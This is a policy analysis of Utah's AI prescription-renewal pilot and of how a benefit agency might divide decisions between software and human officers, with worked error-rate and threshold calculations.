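*Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) puts the number of drugs at 192, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The agreement excludes controlled substances, but the original list ranges from vitamin D to the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can be deadly if a patient starts to bleed internally. The state later dropped two drugs, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

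Human review decreases in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Doctor's review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone else | 5–10% of renewals each month |

This is a sensible order, but the numbers are small. If each patient renews one drug, 250 patients come to an average of 1.3 per drug. A dangerous mistake that happens once in 1,000 renewals has about a 78% chance of not appearing among 250, and a 29% chance of not appearing among all 1,250. (Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports 250 prescriptions for each class of drug, which would be a tougher test.)

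The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the software, without specifying what result would be good enough. The state can cancel the pilot at any time, but nobody has said publicly what would make it do so.

The legal basis is only partly secure. State and federal laws technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. But the FDA could later change its position, and the agreement leaves Doctronic subject to federal law.

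Injured patients keep their right to sue, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the AI. But each prescription still carries a clinician's name, and the state has promised not to discipline clinicians merely for being the named prescriber. This is fair to someone who never saw the case, but patients can't tell from the name who made the decision. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Stanford law professor Michelle Mello is concerned that accountability is unclear and that the pilot will gradually expand. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable drugs.

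### What the pilot has shown so far

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two approved the renewal. Among the cases the software didn't approve, doctors thought it had been too cautious in 31%.

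The 97% figure is generous because the second doctor's review could only raise the approval rate. She saw only the renewals that the first doctor had questioned, and she might have objected to some of the others if she had seen them. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

These results also don't compare the software with ordinary practice. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers how clinicians actually renew prescriptions, often after limited review, which is the right comparison. But the software's agreement with Doctronic's doctors doesn't show how many mistakes ordinary clinicians make. Independent doctors could measure this by judging a mix of renewals by the software and by clinicians, without knowing which was which.

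About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in a status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it knew of no serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Its chair feared that "nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported the board.

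The state refused, and officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already safe because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good reason to continue the first phase, but it can't justify the third, in which most renewals will have no review. The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months.

Utah seems to have learned from the dispute. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more medical pilots the state has since approved. Nolla Health's pilot lets AI prescribe eight acne creams and gels. Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. The other two companies need written approval before they reduce human oversight.

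The state could decide drug by drug whether to fully automate Doctronic's decisions. A few hundred good results might be enough for an allergy tablet, but those results would be little evidence about a blood thinner.

### Automating only the approvals

Doctronic's software approves prescription renewals and passes doubtful ones to a doctor. Canada's immigration department also lets software approve some applications but not refuse them. This design protects people only when a wrong approval does less harm than a wrong refusal. An unjustified benefit payment costs public money, but an unjustified prescription renewal can poison the patient.

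Even for benefits, the agency must not count a partial award as an approval. If a claimant asks for the higher rate and the software awards the lower one, it has refused part of her claim. If the agency pays people by mistake, it also must not demand the money back from those who claimed honestly, or it will create debts like Robodebt's.

The people whose claims the software doesn't approve may also wait longer. Suppose 10,000 claims arrive each month, of which 6,000 are easy and take an officer one hour each, and 4,000 are hard and take three hours each. If software approves all the easy ones, the workload falls from 18,000 hours to 12,000. A manager who sees that officers now handle only 40% of the claims might keep 40% of the staff. Those officers have 7,200 hours a month, enough to decide 2,400 hard claims, so the backlog grows by 1,600 every month. The agency's average waiting time could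 still be low for a while, because thousands of people get their money immediately.

The agency could randomly send officers some easy claims, without identifying them, to make officers less suspicious of the claims the software leaves for them. It could then also compare how officers and the software treat the same kind of claim.

### Deciding only the confident cases

In selective prediction, the software decides a case only when its confidence is above a threshold and defers the rest. It can grant or refuse the cases it decides. By the earlier calculation, which treats both kinds of error alike, the benefit agency's software should decide a claim only if its chance of being wrong is below 1.25%.

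To set the threshold, the agency can take half of its 10,000 test claims, sort them by confidence, and count the errors above several possible thresholds. The results might be:

| Minimum confidence | Claims decided, out of 5,000 | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2,500 | 10 | 0.4% |
| 0.97 | 3,500 | 28 | 0.8% |
| 0.90 | 4,500 | 72 | 1.6% |

At a threshold of 0.97, the software would decide 1,000 more claims than at 0.99. The agency should leave those claims to officers, because the software would get 18 of them wrong, a rate of 1.8%. Its overall error rate would still be below 1.25%, because the easier claims bring down the average.

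The agency should then test the 0.99 threshold on the other 5,000 test claims, because the threshold may have done well on the first half by luck. If the software again decides 2,500 claims, it must make no more than 21 errors for the agency to show, with the usual 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1.25%.

None of this makes the software's confidence reliable on unfamiliar claims. A regression's confidence rises as the weighted total of the answers moves further from the dividing line. On most days, the claimant who suddenly loses her sight once a month can walk to the shops, cook and dress herself. Each of these answers pushes her total further towards refusal, so the model might give a 99% probability that she doesn't qualify. That score measures how strongly her answers resemble those of people whom officers refused, so it can be high even if the training data included few or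 no people with her condition.

The agency therefore needs a separate check for unfamiliar claims. It could compare each claim with the nearest ones in the training data and defer any that are too different. It could also defer any claim that mentions a condition on a list of rare ones, or that comes with a letter describing something the form doesn't ask about. IDx-DR has a similar safeguard in which one algorithm checks the quality of the photographs before another looks for disease. But such checks find only the kinds of problem they are designed to catch, so a claim from someone with an undiagnosed rare condition and no letter may look ordinary.

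### When no qualified person is available

Sometimes nobody would make the decision without the software. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. A patient there who runs out of blood-pressure tablets may stop treatment.

The software then has to do better than nothing, which can be a much lower standard than matching a good doctor. Suppose 1,000 people have diabetic eye disease and half of them see ophthalmologists, who detect 73% of the cases they examine, or 365 people. Software that detects 87% of cases would need to screen only 420 of the 1,000 to find as many. The people it finds would still need a specialist to treat them, so screening alone can't make up for a lack of specialists.

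But doing nothing isn't always worse than making a mistake. A patient on a blood thinner may have a stroke if she stops taking it, but may bleed to death if she keeps taking it after developing an ulcer. The software has to tell these situations apart, however far away the nearest doctor is. A 30-day renewal with an urgent appointment would be safer than a 90-day renewal, because someone could notice a mistake sooner.

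An agency can also create the shortage itself. If it dismisses half its officers, it can't fairly argue a year later that software must decide because nobody else is available. A justification based on a shortage should have an end date, and the agency should have to show that it has tried to hire.

Delay is also a better argument for granting benefits than for refusing them, because a claimant with no savings may urgently need the money, and a faster refusal doesn't meet that need. If officers can't review her claim in time, the agency could make provisional payments until they do and promise not to reclaim them if she applied honestly.

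### What the benefit agency should automate

The benefit agency can now divide its work.

| Part of the work | Who decides | Finding that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Full grants of ordinary claims | Software, if tests support it | A wrongful payment does less harm than a wrongful refusal, and there are thousands of claims for testing |
| Refusals and partial awards | An officer | Wrongful refusals do serious harm and often stay hidden |
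| Claims known to involve the rare condition | An officer with medical guidance | Even a perfect score on all 200 would leave a possible error rate of 1.5% |
| Claims with a missing medical letter | Nobody, until someone gets the letter | The case data are incomplete |
| Fraud accusations | An officer who has checked the bank records | Most of the people flagged may be honest |
| Writing off a debt for hardship | An officer | The law leaves the answer open |

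The agency would need a statute even to automate grants, because they use health data. Suppose it has one, the software grants 4,500 of the next 10,000 claims, and a panel finds that 90 of these claimants (2%) didn't qualify. At £5,000 each, the mistakes cost £450,000. If officers had decided the same claims, their time would have cost £225,000. At their usual error rate of 1%, they would also have refused about 44 entitled people, who would have lost £20,000 each. The total would have been about £1.1 million. Officers probably make fewer mistakes on easy claims, but they would have to refuse fewer than about one in 400 entitled people to cost less than the software.

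It is less clear whether software should refuse claims. The agency's tests might show that the model gets fewer than 1.2% of ordinary claims wrong, but this would not show that its refusals meet the 1.25% limit, because the figure combines grants and refusals. If 4,000 of the 10,000 test claims were refusals and contained 80 of the 100 errors, 2% of the refusals would be wrong. The agency could reasonably let software refuse ordinary claims if a panel checked thousands of the model's proposed refusals and found far fewer mistakes than officers make, provided that an independent person heard any objection before the money stopped.

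Allowing software to grant claims but not refuse them also helps people who have the rare condition but haven't been diagnosed. The software may fail to recognise them, but the worst it can do is pass their claims to an officer. The officer may still refuse them wrongly, so she should phone them before refusing and ask whether their symptoms come and go.

The agency should then have the panel check 200 random grants a month, and stop the software if ten or more are wrong. With a true error rate of 2%, this would stop it by mistake in fewer than one month in 100. If the rate rose to 8%, the check would have about a 96% chance of catching it in the first month. The agency should also suspend the software whenever the criteria, the form or the model changes, until the software passes a new test. The agency also has to keep enough trained officers to take the claims back, or it won't be able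 to switch the software off.
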